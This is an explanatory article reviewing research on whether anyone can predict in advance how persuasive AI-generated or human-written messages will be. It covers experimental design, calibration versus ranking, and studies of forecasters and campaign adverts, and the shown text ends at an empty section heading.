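# Can anyone predict in advance how persuasive an AI-generated message will be?

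## What does it mean to predict how persuasive a message will be?

Persuasion research is the study of how messages change what people think and do. For most of the field's history, the messages came from people, such as campaigners and advertisers. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers have also measured how persuasive large language models (LLMs) are. LLMs are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Researchers usually measure persuasion with a survey experiment, in which they give a message to some participants but not others, then compare the two groups' opinions.

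An experiment of this kind shows how persuasive a message is only after people have read it. A campaign with fifty draft adverts, or an AI developer about to release a model, would like to know sooner. Whether anyone can tell them depends a good deal on which question they are asking, because "how persuasive will this be?" can mean several things, and a forecaster who predicts one of them well can be very bad at predicting another.

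*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experimental literature, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes persuasion from coercion: persuasion works through a person's own thinking and decision-making, in a way the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion does this openly, with reasons and evidence. Manipulation does it covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation, since an argument built from true but carefully selected facts falls somewhere in between. A model told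 to change people's minds will usually use a mixture of these methods, and experiments measure their combined effect, so a correct forecast of its size would not show whether the influence was fair.

### Why the effect is a difference between groups

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran what was then the largest set of experiments on the subject, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the group that talked with the persuasive model minus the average final rating in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the averages are 58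 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp).

The subtraction is meaningful because people are assigned to groups at random. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), attitudes before any persuasion had a standard deviation of about 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, so scores of 25 and 75 were both common. Yet when 1,500 people were randomly assigned to three groups, the groups' average starting attitudes were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3. The groups were similar enough that a large gap at the end would have pointed to the treatment.

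The groups were not identical, though. With about 500 people in each group and a spread that wide, the standard error of the difference between two averages is roughly 1.6 points, so a two-point gap can easily arise by chance. Researchers reduce this error by recruiting more people and by using each person's earlier rating to adjust the comparison, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

Without a control group, a change in people's ratings after they read a message doesn't show that the message caused it. People change their answers for all sorts of reasons, such as thinking harder the second time or guessing what the researcher hopes to see. Methodologists call this kind of before-and-after comparison a one-group pretest-posttest design, and *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education*, a workshop guide for medical educators, uses it as the example of a popular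 design that cannot establish cause. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) illustrates the problem. People discussed a contentious subject while an AI assistant suggested politer ways of phrasing their messages, and on average their opinions moved a little. Opinions moved just as much in the control conversations, where the assistant made no suggestions, so someone looking only at the before-and-after figures would have wrongly credited the assistant with the shift.

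Regression to the mean can also look like persuasion. People who give an extreme rating today will tend to give a milder one next time, because extreme ratings are partly due to chance. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of small misdeeds from 1 to 9. Their chatbot argued for leniency where a rating was above 5 and for strictness where it was below 5. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, but regression to the mean would also move ratings in these directions. The average rating of misdeeds that participants did not discuss stayed at 5.4, but it combines high and low starting ratings, whose changes could cancel out. The researchers ran separate analyses to rule regression out. A control group with the same extreme starting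 ratings would have measured its effect directly.

The meaning of a measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Some experiments give the control group nothing to read. In a propaganda study by Goldstein and colleagues, described by Noels and colleagues, 24.4% of people who had read no article agreed with its thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a version written by GPT-3, an early language model. That is an effect of about 19 percentage points. Chatbot experiments more often have the control group chat about a neutral topic, so that the novelty of talking to a machine affects both groups equally. Control participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted about travel, which was sensible because half the topics being tested concerned AI chatbots.

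Other researchers compare AI with a human persuader instead of an empty baseline. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled such comparisons and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human messages, which is practically nothing. Both kinds of message could still work well, and the difference varied a lot from study to study.

### How researchers test AI messages, and what they usually find

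Most tests take one of two forms. In a static test, the participant reads a finished text, often around 200 words, then answers the opinion questions. In a conversational test, the participant exchanges typed messages with the model first. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Their static messages shifted opinions by about 7 percentage points, and conversation with the same models added 2.9 points in one comparison and 3.6 in another. Noels and colleagues report that other teams have found conversation no better than a single text, so the advantage seems to depend on how the experimenters set up the dialogue.

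Typical effects on a 0 to 100 scale run from about 6 or 7 points for a text to around 10 points for a conversation. A month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

Larger effects in the literature often come from a different way of measuring persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with leading models of 2025 against a placebo group that watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. In the first experiment, the effects ranged from about 12 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and the issue. But the study reduced a five-point agreement scale to two values, counting any support as 1 and indifference or opposition as 0. A person who moves from "neither" to "somewhat agree" counts as a complete conversion on that measure,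 but as a modest change on a 0 to 100 scale. A forecaster therefore needs to know which scale an experiment will use before giving a meaningful number.

Persuasion can also be measured by what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) recorded whether people signed a real petition or donated money. Another measure is how convincing readers say a message is, which can differ from how much it changed their minds.

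### Four things a forecast can get right

Suppose an experiment tests three messages in favour of a policy, with groups so large that sampling error hardly matters. Average support is 50.0 in the control group, 53.0 after message A, 51.5 after message B and 49.5 after message C. Two forecasters, Ada and Ben, wrote down their predictions beforehand.

| Message | Average support | Actual effect (pp) | Ada's forecast (pp) | Ben's forecast (pp) |
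|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53.0 | +3.0 | +8.0 | +2.0 |
| B | 51.5 | +1.5 | +5.0 | +2.5 |
| C | 49.5 | −0.5 | +4.0 | 0.0 |

The simplest prediction is whether a message will work at all. Ada predicted that all three would, but she was wrong about C, which moved people slightly in the opposite direction. Ben predicted that C would have no effect, which was nearly right.

Ada does better than Ben, reversing the earlier result, when the task is to predict which of two messages works better. She put A above B, as the public did, while Ben put B above A. The natural score for this task is pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that a forecaster puts in the right order. Guessing gives 50%. Ada ordered all three pairs correctly and scores 100%, while Ben got two of three. Medical statisticians judge risk models with a similar measure, the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance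 across multiple studies* defines it as the share of pairs, one patient with the outcome and one without, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had it.

With many messages, researchers more often report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely forecasts and results follow a straight line, while rank correlation measures only how well their orderings match. Ada's forecasts have a perfect rank correlation of 1 and an ordinary correlation of 0.93, and Ben's have an ordinary correlation of 0.81. A correlation for A and B alone would be worthless because any two points lie on a line, so it could only be 1 or −1.

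Neither kind of correlation measures whether the predicted effects are the right size. If every forecast equals *a* + *b* × the true effect, the correlation is exactly 1 for any *a* and any positive *b*. A forecaster could add ten points to every forecast, or multiply every forecast by five, without changing the correlation.

Calibration is how closely the predicted sizes match the observed ones. Perfect forecasts would have *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. As a rough check, we can compare averages. Ada predicted 5.7 pp on average and the true figure was 1.3, so she overshot by more than four points. She ranked A and B in the right order, but predicted 8 pp instead of 3 for A and 5 instead of 1.5 for B. Ben's average of 1.5 pp was very close to the true figure. *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction, similarly notes that a model can rank patients well by risk and still overestimate every patient's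 risk.

Ada's pattern appears in real data. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to imitate more than a thousand Americans in five social science experiments, none of which was chosen to test AI persuasion. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92, but they were too large by a median factor of 4.9. The correlation is impressive, though it rests on five studies.

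Which forecaster is better depends on the job. A campaign that can send only one message should hire Ada. Ben is the better choice for someone who has to say whether a message moves opinion by more than 5 percentage points, because Ada would have wrongly predicted that A does. In a real experiment, even a perfect forecaster could not match the measured effects exactly, because they contain sampling error.

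The last thing to forecast is how the effect varies across the audience. An average effect of 3 pp might mean 3 points for everyone, or 6 points for opponents of the policy and none for its supporters. Such differences can be big. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the average conversation moved people by 9.4 pp overall and by 15.2 pp among those who had disagreed at the start. A forecaster who predicts average effects well may still predict these differences poorly. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with average effects across survey experiments, but only weakly with how those effects varied by traits such as gender and ethnicity.

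All four are forecasts of a *change*, and knowing what people already think is a poor substitute for predicting that change. In the example, someone who predicted 51 for every group would have been within two points of every average while knowing nothing about the messages. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found the same gap in simulated survey respondents. How closely the simulated answers resembled real ones was only weakly related to how well they reproduced the effects of an experiment.

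### One message, a strategy, a conversation or a whole model

Ada and Ben were predicting how persuasive single, finished texts would be. A forecaster can also make predictions about a type of message, for instance whether arguments full of facts persuade people more than personal stories do. Such a prediction is about an average over many texts, and individual texts may differ widely from it. Conversations raise a different difficulty, because their words don't exist beforehand and about half of them will come from the participant. The forecaster has only the model, its instructions and perhaps a description of the participant to go on. A forecaster can also predict how far a whole model will move people on average, over many issues and conversations.

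Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, gave their models eight different sets of instructions, and the one that called for facts and evidence did best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points against 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage when they reused that instruction in their first experiment, although the earlier result had made one reasonable to expect. Their second experiment also found no overall advantage. Effects were somewhat larger with the factual instruction for Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but the gains were small relative to their margins of error. The instruction clearly made OpenAI's models less persuasive. In the second experiment, GPT-5's effect on the yes-or-no measure was 20 points with the plain instruction and 11 with the factual one.

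The ranking of whole models was more consistent. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, even though newer versions had replaced three of the four models in between. Two policy issues are too few to show that this ranking holds generally, and on one of them Grok finished slightly ahead of OpenAI's model in the first experiment. Still, someone who had seen the first results could have made a decent guess at the order in the second, though not at which of two arguments by Claude would be more persuasive.

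A model's name is not always enough to make that guess. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-4o that came out seven months apart. The two are thought to be the same size, but they differed in the training OpenAI applied after the initial learning from text. The older release moved people's views by 8.6 percentage points and the newer one by 11.8.

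## Can people tell in advance which messages will persuade?

Political campaigns spend a lot of money on consultants who help them decide what to tell voters. Much of that advice is a forecast that one message will win over more people than another. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, checked such forecasts against a large experiment and found that the forecasters did badly.

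### Campaign professionals and the public

The researchers collected 172 short messages that practitioners had already used, for instance in voter guides or on politicians' social media accounts. The messages covered 21 political issues, including student debt, border security and the legalisation of marijuana. Two of the marijuana messages came from the same advocacy group, the Marijuana Policy Project. One, which appears in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), cites a Gallup poll in which 66% of people supported legalisation. The other, which appears in Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, is about how the government could spend money on testing rape kits and treating addiction instead of on arresting people for possession. It's easy to invent a reason why either would be more persuasive, since people like to side with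 a majority and also like to see public money well spent.

The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 Americans to a treatment group that read messages on three issues or a control group that read none. Everyone then gave their opinions on the issues, which produced 67,215 observations. The researchers estimated how persuasive each message was by comparing the two groups' opinions.

The forecasters were 1,524 practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, who made about 15 predictions each, and 21,247 members of the public, who made about three each. According to Cosmos, 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade, and 91% had helped develop political messages.

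Both groups predicted the effects barely better than chance. The practitioners had a more realistic idea of how persuadable people are, while members of the public expected the messages to have much more effect than they did. Lowering every forecast by the same amount corrects this calibration error without changing the order of the messages. Once Broockman and colleagues allowed for the public's inflated expectations, the practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public at telling which messages would persuade more.

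Practitioners with long careers, and those who called themselves experts on the issue in question, did no better than the rest. Differences in practitioners' demographics and sources of information also explained little of the variation in their accuracy. This suggests that the sample's political imbalance (72% Democrats, 11% Republicans) does not account for the poor results.

People can do this job for ten years without getting better at predicting which messages will persuade, probably because they rarely find out whether they were right. A campaign sends out dozens of messages while the news, the economy and the opposing campaign are also changing people's minds, so the election result is very weak evidence of how well any one message worked. In Yale University's account of the study, Kalla advises running survey experiments, as some campaigns already do, instead of trusting intuition.

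Even people who learn a relevant result may not use it. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, academics and policy practitioners predicted the effects of an intervention. Telling them that a pilot had found no effect didn't significantly change their forecasts overall. People who did not claim expertise in the subject became more pessimistic, but self-described experts hardly changed their forecasts.

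The campaign result doesn't prove that people know nothing about persuasion, for two reasons. First, a professional had already judged every message good enough to publish. Practitioners might be good at rejecting hopeless drafts and still be unable to rank the rest. Second, the experiment had fewer than 400 observations per message on average, so the measured effects contain considerable sampling error. Even someone who knew the true effects would have ranked some pairs differently from the measured results. This matters more if the true effects are close together, which they may be. Neither point helps a campaign much, though, because it pays consultants to choose among plausible messages.

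The practitioners also disagreed with one another, according to *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford's notes on an interview with Broockman. They therefore seem not to have shared a mistaken theory, which would have made their forecasts wrong in the same way. Stafford suspects that people are bad at setting aside their own reaction to an advert, which is a particular problem for campaign staff, who tend to be younger and more political than the voters they need to persuade. This guess is plausible, and it suggests that people who resemble the audience might make better forecasts.

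### Do people understand an audience like themselves?

Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on climate change in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*. Sceptics seem, if anything, to be worse than other people at predicting how sceptics respond to climate news, which is the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The researchers started with 3.6 million news articles and narrowed them to 550 by sampling at random, limiting the length to 500 words and asking people which articles were really about climate change. Sceptics, moderates and advocates of climate action also judged how persuasive the articles would be. The researchers then took the 20 or so articles that each group considered most likely to persuade a sceptic, 60 in all. Another 795 people predicted how these articles would affect sceptical, moderate and supportive readers,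 on a scale from −10 to +10. Each article received about ten forecasts from each of the three groups.

Everyone expected the articles to persuade moderates and advocates. Advocates and moderates predicted almost no effect on sceptical readers, while sceptics predicted that the articles would make people like themselves more opposed to climate policy.

The researchers then recruited 1,000 sceptics, of whom 935 remained in the analysis. Two thirds read one of the 60 articles, and the rest read something unrelated, such as an article on space exploration. The climate articles increased belief in the seriousness of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies, willingness to act or donations. The advocates' forecast of no change was therefore right about three of the four outcomes. The sceptics' forecast of a backfire was wrong about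 all four.

Tohidi and colleagues suggest that sceptics misjudge other sceptics because people form their picture of a group from its most visible members, and the sceptics they hear about are often the most stubborn. A sceptic with mild doubts may therefore assume that most other sceptics are harder to persuade than they really are. Participants with weaker doubts did respond more to the articles than those with stronger doubts.

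The study also tested whether forecasters could tell which articles would be more persuasive. It plotted each article's actual effect against its predicted effect, and the slope was close to zero for all three groups of forecasters, so articles with higher forecasts did not tend to be more persuasive. But the test was weak. With about 620 people spread over 60 articles, each article had only about ten readers, and an average over ten people is so noisy that the test could easily miss a modest amount of forecasting skill. The forecasts were also averages over about ten people, and noise in them would flatten the slope.

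Comparing larger groups of articles avoids much of this problem. For 35 of the articles, sceptics and advocates both predicted a backfire. For another 21, the advocates predicted that the articles would persuade sceptics. If the advocates could tell good articles from bad ones, the 21 should have worked better. Hundreds of people read articles from each set, and the two sets had similar effects. The comparison could have missed a small difference, but the advocates' optimism about the 21 articles seems to have had little predictive value.

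In one study, Americans overestimated how much political messages would persuade the general public, while in the other they underestimated how much climate news would persuade sceptics. Perhaps people think the general public is gullible and committed opponents can't be persuaded. If so, forecasts for a hostile audience need a different correction from forecasts for a general one.

### Choosing the best of five AI messages

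None of these messages came from AI. The most direct evidence on AI-written text comes from *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025). In late 2022, the researchers used GPT-3 to write 50 messages in favour of a ban on smoking in public places, and GPT-3.5 to write 50 in favour of a ban on assault weapons. For each ban, 300 people who supported it read five messages drawn at random and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade someone else.

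New participants then read a randomly chosen AI message, an AI message that someone had picked, a message written by an ordinary person, or a text on an irrelevant subject such as the history of skiing. The effects below are relative to the irrelevant text.

| Message | Smoking ban (pp) | Assault weapons ban (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, drawn at random | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| AI-written, picked from five | 5.04 | 2.35 |
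| Written by a person | 3.36 | 2.35 |

The picked messages did better than the random ones on both issues, but neither difference was statistically significant. When Bai and colleagues combined the two experiments, the advantage was 0.94 points (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88), which just misses the usual standard of significance. An extra point would be a large improvement on messages whose effect is only two to four points, but the data are also compatible with no benefit, so the result is inconclusive.

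The skill implied by a gain of 0.94 points depends on how much the 50 messages differed in persuasiveness, because choosing among nearly identical messages gains little. If the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and a chooser's judgements correlate with them at *r*, then picking the best of five gains about 1.16 × *r* × *s* on average. If *s* is 2 points, a perfect judge would gain 2.3 points, and a gain of 0.94 implies a correlation of about 0.4, which is respectable. If *s* is only 1 point, the same gain implies a correlation of about 0.8, which would be remarkable given how people did on campaign messages. The experiments had only 300 to 500 readers spread over 50 messages, too few to show which value of *s* is closer to the truth.

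The models were also early, and each set of 50 messages came from a single prompt. A person choosing among texts written in different styles by several current models would have more variety to work with, but might not choose any better.

### Why a convincing message may not persuade

The people in these studies predicted how a message would affect others. Campaign designers often use a simpler method called pretesting. They show draft messages to audience members, ask how convincing each one is and use the message with the highest rating. This rating is the message's perceived persuasiveness, and the method works only if higher-rated messages also change more minds.

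Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, tested that assumption in 2018 by reviewing 151 comparisons between two messages. The message that people expected or rated to be more persuasive was the more effective one in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than guessing. The margin of error with 151 pairs is about eight percentage points either way, so the ratings may have had some value, but they were a poor guide for choosing between any two particular messages.

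People's ratings can fail to identify messages that persuade better than a standard one. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* (2023), Pink and colleagues asked people to rate many short health messages early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and several seemed more persuasive than a standard message. They then tested four messages in an experiment. All four increased people's intentions to follow public health guidance compared with no message, but across three studies, none consistently beat the standard message.

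Defenders of ratings cite a different kind of evidence, that ratings correlate with attitudes and even behaviour. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after adjusting for measurement error. Noar and colleagues later found that people who gave anti-smoking messages higher ratings were somewhat more likely to quit. It seems natural to conclude from these findings that ratings can identify the more persuasive message.

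O'Keefe replies that these correlations compare people, while a campaign needs to compare messages. People who rate a message higher can be the ones it persuades more, even when the higher-rated message is not the more persuasive one. In an invented example, three people read message A and three others read message B. Each rates the message out of 10, and the researchers measure how far each person's opinion moves.

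| Message | Ratings | Opinion shifts (pp) | Average rating | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 4 |

Across the six people, readers who gave a higher rating generally shifted more, with a correlation of 0.83. Yet message A has the higher average rating and message B has the larger effect, so a campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the wrong message. The correlation arises because some readers are more receptive than others to whatever they read. O'Keefe's 2018 review mistakenly treated correlations across people as evidence about messages, and O'Keefe later withdrew the argument.

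*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* reports statistical analyses of several data sets, some of them on messages that use fear, which favour the view that finding a message effective leads people to change their minds. If that is right, ratings measure a step towards persuasion. But a message can also work in ways that readers don't notice or don't credit. In the example, each extra rating point goes with one extra point of opinion change for both messages, but B still persuades more because it moves people two points further at any given rating. A causal link therefore makes ratings more promising but doesn't guarantee that they rank messages correctly. Researchers would have to compare the average ratings and measured effects of many messages to find out whether they do.

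O'Keefe suggests pretesting messages by measuring people's attitudes or intentions after they read each one. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This is useful for a campaign that can't observe behaviour, but it requires running a small experiment instead of predicting which message will persuade.

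The difference between how convincing a message seems and how far it changes opinions matters for AI text because ratings are so easy to collect. A developer could ask thousands of people which of two model replies is more convincing. Using more raters would reduce the sampling error, but the ratings still wouldn't measure how far each reply changes opinions.

### Do persuaders know when they have succeeded?

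Someone trying to persuade a partner in conversation can see objections, concessions and changes of tone, which the author of a leaflet can't. They still can't easily judge how well they are doing, because they never see what their partner would have thought without the conversation. A partner who softens may have been about to do so anyway, or may only be polite, and one who argues to the end may change their mind the next day.

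Research on political conversations suggests that people's sense of their own influence depends partly on things unrelated to their actual influence. People who knew more about politics believed they had less influence on their conversation partners, both when Democrats talked with Republicans and when Democrats talked among themselves. But political knowledge had no effect on their actual influence. People with more extreme views also thought they had less influence, though only in conversations across party lines.

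Well-informed people may be more aware of how complicated the issues are, or of how rarely anyone changes their mind. Their modesty did not indicate worse results. These findings do not show how accurate people are overall, and judging one's own conversation is a different task from comparing two written messages. Still, a persuader's impression of a conversation is weak evidence of its effect, even though the persuader has seen the other person's replies.

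### Where people forecast better

People have some ability to predict the results of experiments in general. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and tested different ways of motivating them, such as payment per key press, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. They then asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work under 15 of these treatments. The average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

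The experts as a group had smaller errors than non-experts, but they were no better at putting the treatments in order. Similarly, campaign practitioners' advantage over the public came from knowing roughly how large the effects would be. Professors with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate than their colleagues.

The average forecast does well because its squared error equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. For example, if a message's true effect is 3 points and three people predict 1, 4 and 7, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The mean forecast is 4, and its squared error is 1, which is 7 minus the forecasts' variance of 6. Averaging therefore removes the errors on which people differ but keeps the errors they share, so if everyone overestimates by 5 points, the average does too.

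Pooling can also improve a ranking, and in principle the gain is enormous. If each person's forecasts correlate with the true effects at *r*, and their errors are independent, the average of *n* people's forecasts has a correlation of

*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*n*).

If forecasts and effects follow bell curves, a person whose forecasts correlate with messages' actual effects at *r* = 0.1 would order about 53% of pairs of messages correctly, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The average of 100 such people's forecasts would have a correlation of 0.71 and order about 75% of pairs correctly.

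Real forecasters, however, share many of their errors. They may all be impressed by the same elegant sentence or underestimate the same dull statistic. If each person's forecasts correlate with the truth at 0.1 and with other people's forecasts at 0.2, the average forecast of even an unlimited crowd can't correlate with the truth above 0.22, which means picking the more persuasive message in about 57% of pairs. Campaign practitioners disagree with one another, so averaging their forecasts could cancel out some of their errors. But the climate study averaged the forecasts of about ten people in each group, and the averages still failed to distinguish the articles. In other survey experiments, pooled forecasts by ordinary people have been accurate enough to be used as a benchmark for GPT-4.

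Academics and practitioners have also beaten the public at forecasting the effects of attempts to change attitudes. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) compared 14,076 forecasts with 75 measured effects of interventions meant to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes. The academics were better at identifying interventions that would fail, and the practitioners at identifying those that would work. A campaign that can afford to test several ideas might therefore prefer the practitioners' advice, while one about to spend its whole budget on a single idea has more reason to listen to the academics.

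*Politicizing mask-wearing* is closer to the task of choosing a message. In it, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages about wearing masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But all three groups overestimated the effects, and seven messages are too few to show much about how well people can rank messages.

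Predicting more accurately than the public does not require much skill. In *When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public*, 242 academics predicted the effects of 11 climate interventions more accurately than 574 members of the public, but no more accurately than a simple rule of thumb. When most effects are small, someone who always predicts "no effect" will also have small errors, but cannot identify the best intervention.

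Several differences help explain why DellaVigna and Pope's experts did so much better than Broockman and colleagues' practitioners. Paying people and comparing them with their peers are different kinds of motivation that economists and psychologists have studied for decades, whereas two messages in favour of legalising marijuana may differ only in which fact they mention, and there is little theory for predicting which fact matters more. The key-pressing treatments also had widely different effects, and about 550 people took part in each, so their ranking was fairly clear. Before the experts made their forecasts, DellaVigna and Pope told them the results of three other treatments, which gave them a sense of scale. The most impressive figure is also for the average forecast of 208 experts, whereas a campaign usually relies on the judgement of a few people.

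Forecasting behaviour is no easier when the options are similar. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 53 programmes to encourage members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Many of the programmes combined similar reminders and small rewards, and forecasters failed to predict which would work best. Choosing among fifty drafts by the same language model is much more like this problem than like choosing between paying people and not paying them.

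## How much difference between messages is there to predict?

Broockman and colleagues found that campaign practitioners' forecasts of which messages would persuade were close to chance. The practitioners may have judged poorly, or the messages may have differed too little for the experiment to measure the differences reliably. To tell which, we need to know how much messages really differ in persuasiveness and how accurately experiments measure those differences.

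Most of the evidence is about messages written by people. It is probably a fair guide to AI messages, which are about as persuasive on average, but how much persuasiveness varies between messages could be different. Fifty drafts from one prompt are probably more alike than fifty adverts from different campaigns, which would make the drafts harder to rank.

### Do some kinds of message persuade more?

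People who write persuasive messages have to choose whether to tell a story or give an argument, and whether to describe the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 meta-analyses, each about one such choice, which together cover 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. Every study compared two versions of a message, so the results show how much more persuasive one version was than the other, not whether either one persuaded people.

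The review expresses each difference as a correlation, *r*, between which version people read and how persuaded they were. The median across the 30 choices was 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this to three points of IQ and call it small, but it would be quite large in politics. On a 0 to 100 scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25, it equals 5 points, while a whole AI-written text typically moves people by only 6 or 7. Political messages probably differ by less than this, since many of the reviewed studies were about purchases, donations or health, where people may hold weaker opinions. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that the averages may be inflated, because studies that find little difference are less likely to be published.

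A writer also needs to know how consistent the advantage is. The review therefore gives a 95% prediction interval for each choice, which is the range where the result of a new study would probably fall. (A confidence interval is narrower, because it only shows where the *average* probably lies.)

| Choice | Studies | Average *r* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of acting, or costs of not acting | 165 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
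| Story, or no story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Severe threat, or mild threat | 55 | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| More evidence, or less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values. For example, stories make messages more persuasive on average, but in a new application the version without a story could easily be more persuasive. The two exceptions were giving more evidence and a sales technique that confuses people with an odd phrase and then immediately presents the request in a favourable light.

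If the differences follow a bell curve, these intervals imply that the version with a story should be more persuasive about 78% of the time, and the version that emphasises benefits about 58% of the time. But the researchers built these pairs to differ in one respect, whereas two real messages differ in dozens, and the rule about stories covers only one of them.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found little sign that specifying conditions, such as the audience or the medium, makes the rules more reliable. Even when they picked the most favourable condition for each choice, *r* typically rose by only 0.06, and combining two conditions raised it by 0.07. Most prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values. There may be better conditions that nobody has studied, though, because only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies to examine one condition and only nine had enough to examine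 two.

The individual studies were also small. Detecting an *r* of 0.10 with 80% probability takes about 780 participants, and the median study had 161. A practitioner who follows the advice of one study can easily end up with the wrong rule.

### How much do campaign adverts differ?

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on a complete archive of campaigns' own experiments, which researchers rarely get to see. The company Swayable ran the 146 experiments for 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 video adverts or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving. Publication bias is not a concern because the campaigns could not hold back disappointing results.

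Measured effects vary more than true effects because sampling error adds variation. Hewitt and colleagues removed this extra variation statistically. In a simplified example, if the measured effects have a variance of 2 and sampling error accounts for 1 of that, the true effects have a variance of 1.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (pp) | Standard deviation of true effects (pp) | People per advert |
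|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 | 479 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 348 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 717 |

The standard deviation is about half the average effect, so it is common for an advert to be 50% more persuasive than average. This matters to a campaign that shows an advert to millions of people, but the absolute differences a forecaster has to predict are tiny. Two adverts picked at random from the presidential race would typically differ by about 0.4 points.

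The researchers then checked whether any feature of an advert predicted its success. Research assistants coded the adverts for features such as negative tone, appeals to anger, new facts and testimonials. The features associated with larger effects changed from one set of elections to another. A feature was statistically significant in the same direction in every set where it could be compared in only one of 39 cases. In that case, pushier adverts did more for candidates' favourability in both 2020 sets, though not for vote choice. This result is shaky because the assistants often disagreed about which adverts were pushy.

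A feature with a small but real advantage could fail this strict test by chance. If it had a 50% chance of reaching significance in each of three sets, it would do so in all three only one time in eight. A combined model of the main features explained up to 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.57, but it explained none in another set of elections. Hewitt and colleagues also fitted the model to the same results it was explaining, whereas a forecaster needs to know the pattern before seeing the results.

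The persuasiveness of individual adverts seems to be more stable than rules about what makes adverts persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which other researchers had tested policy adverts twice, six months apart. The adverts that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time. So there are real differences to predict, and some last for months, even though nobody has found a description of the better adverts that holds from one election to the next.

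### What would a perfect forecaster score?

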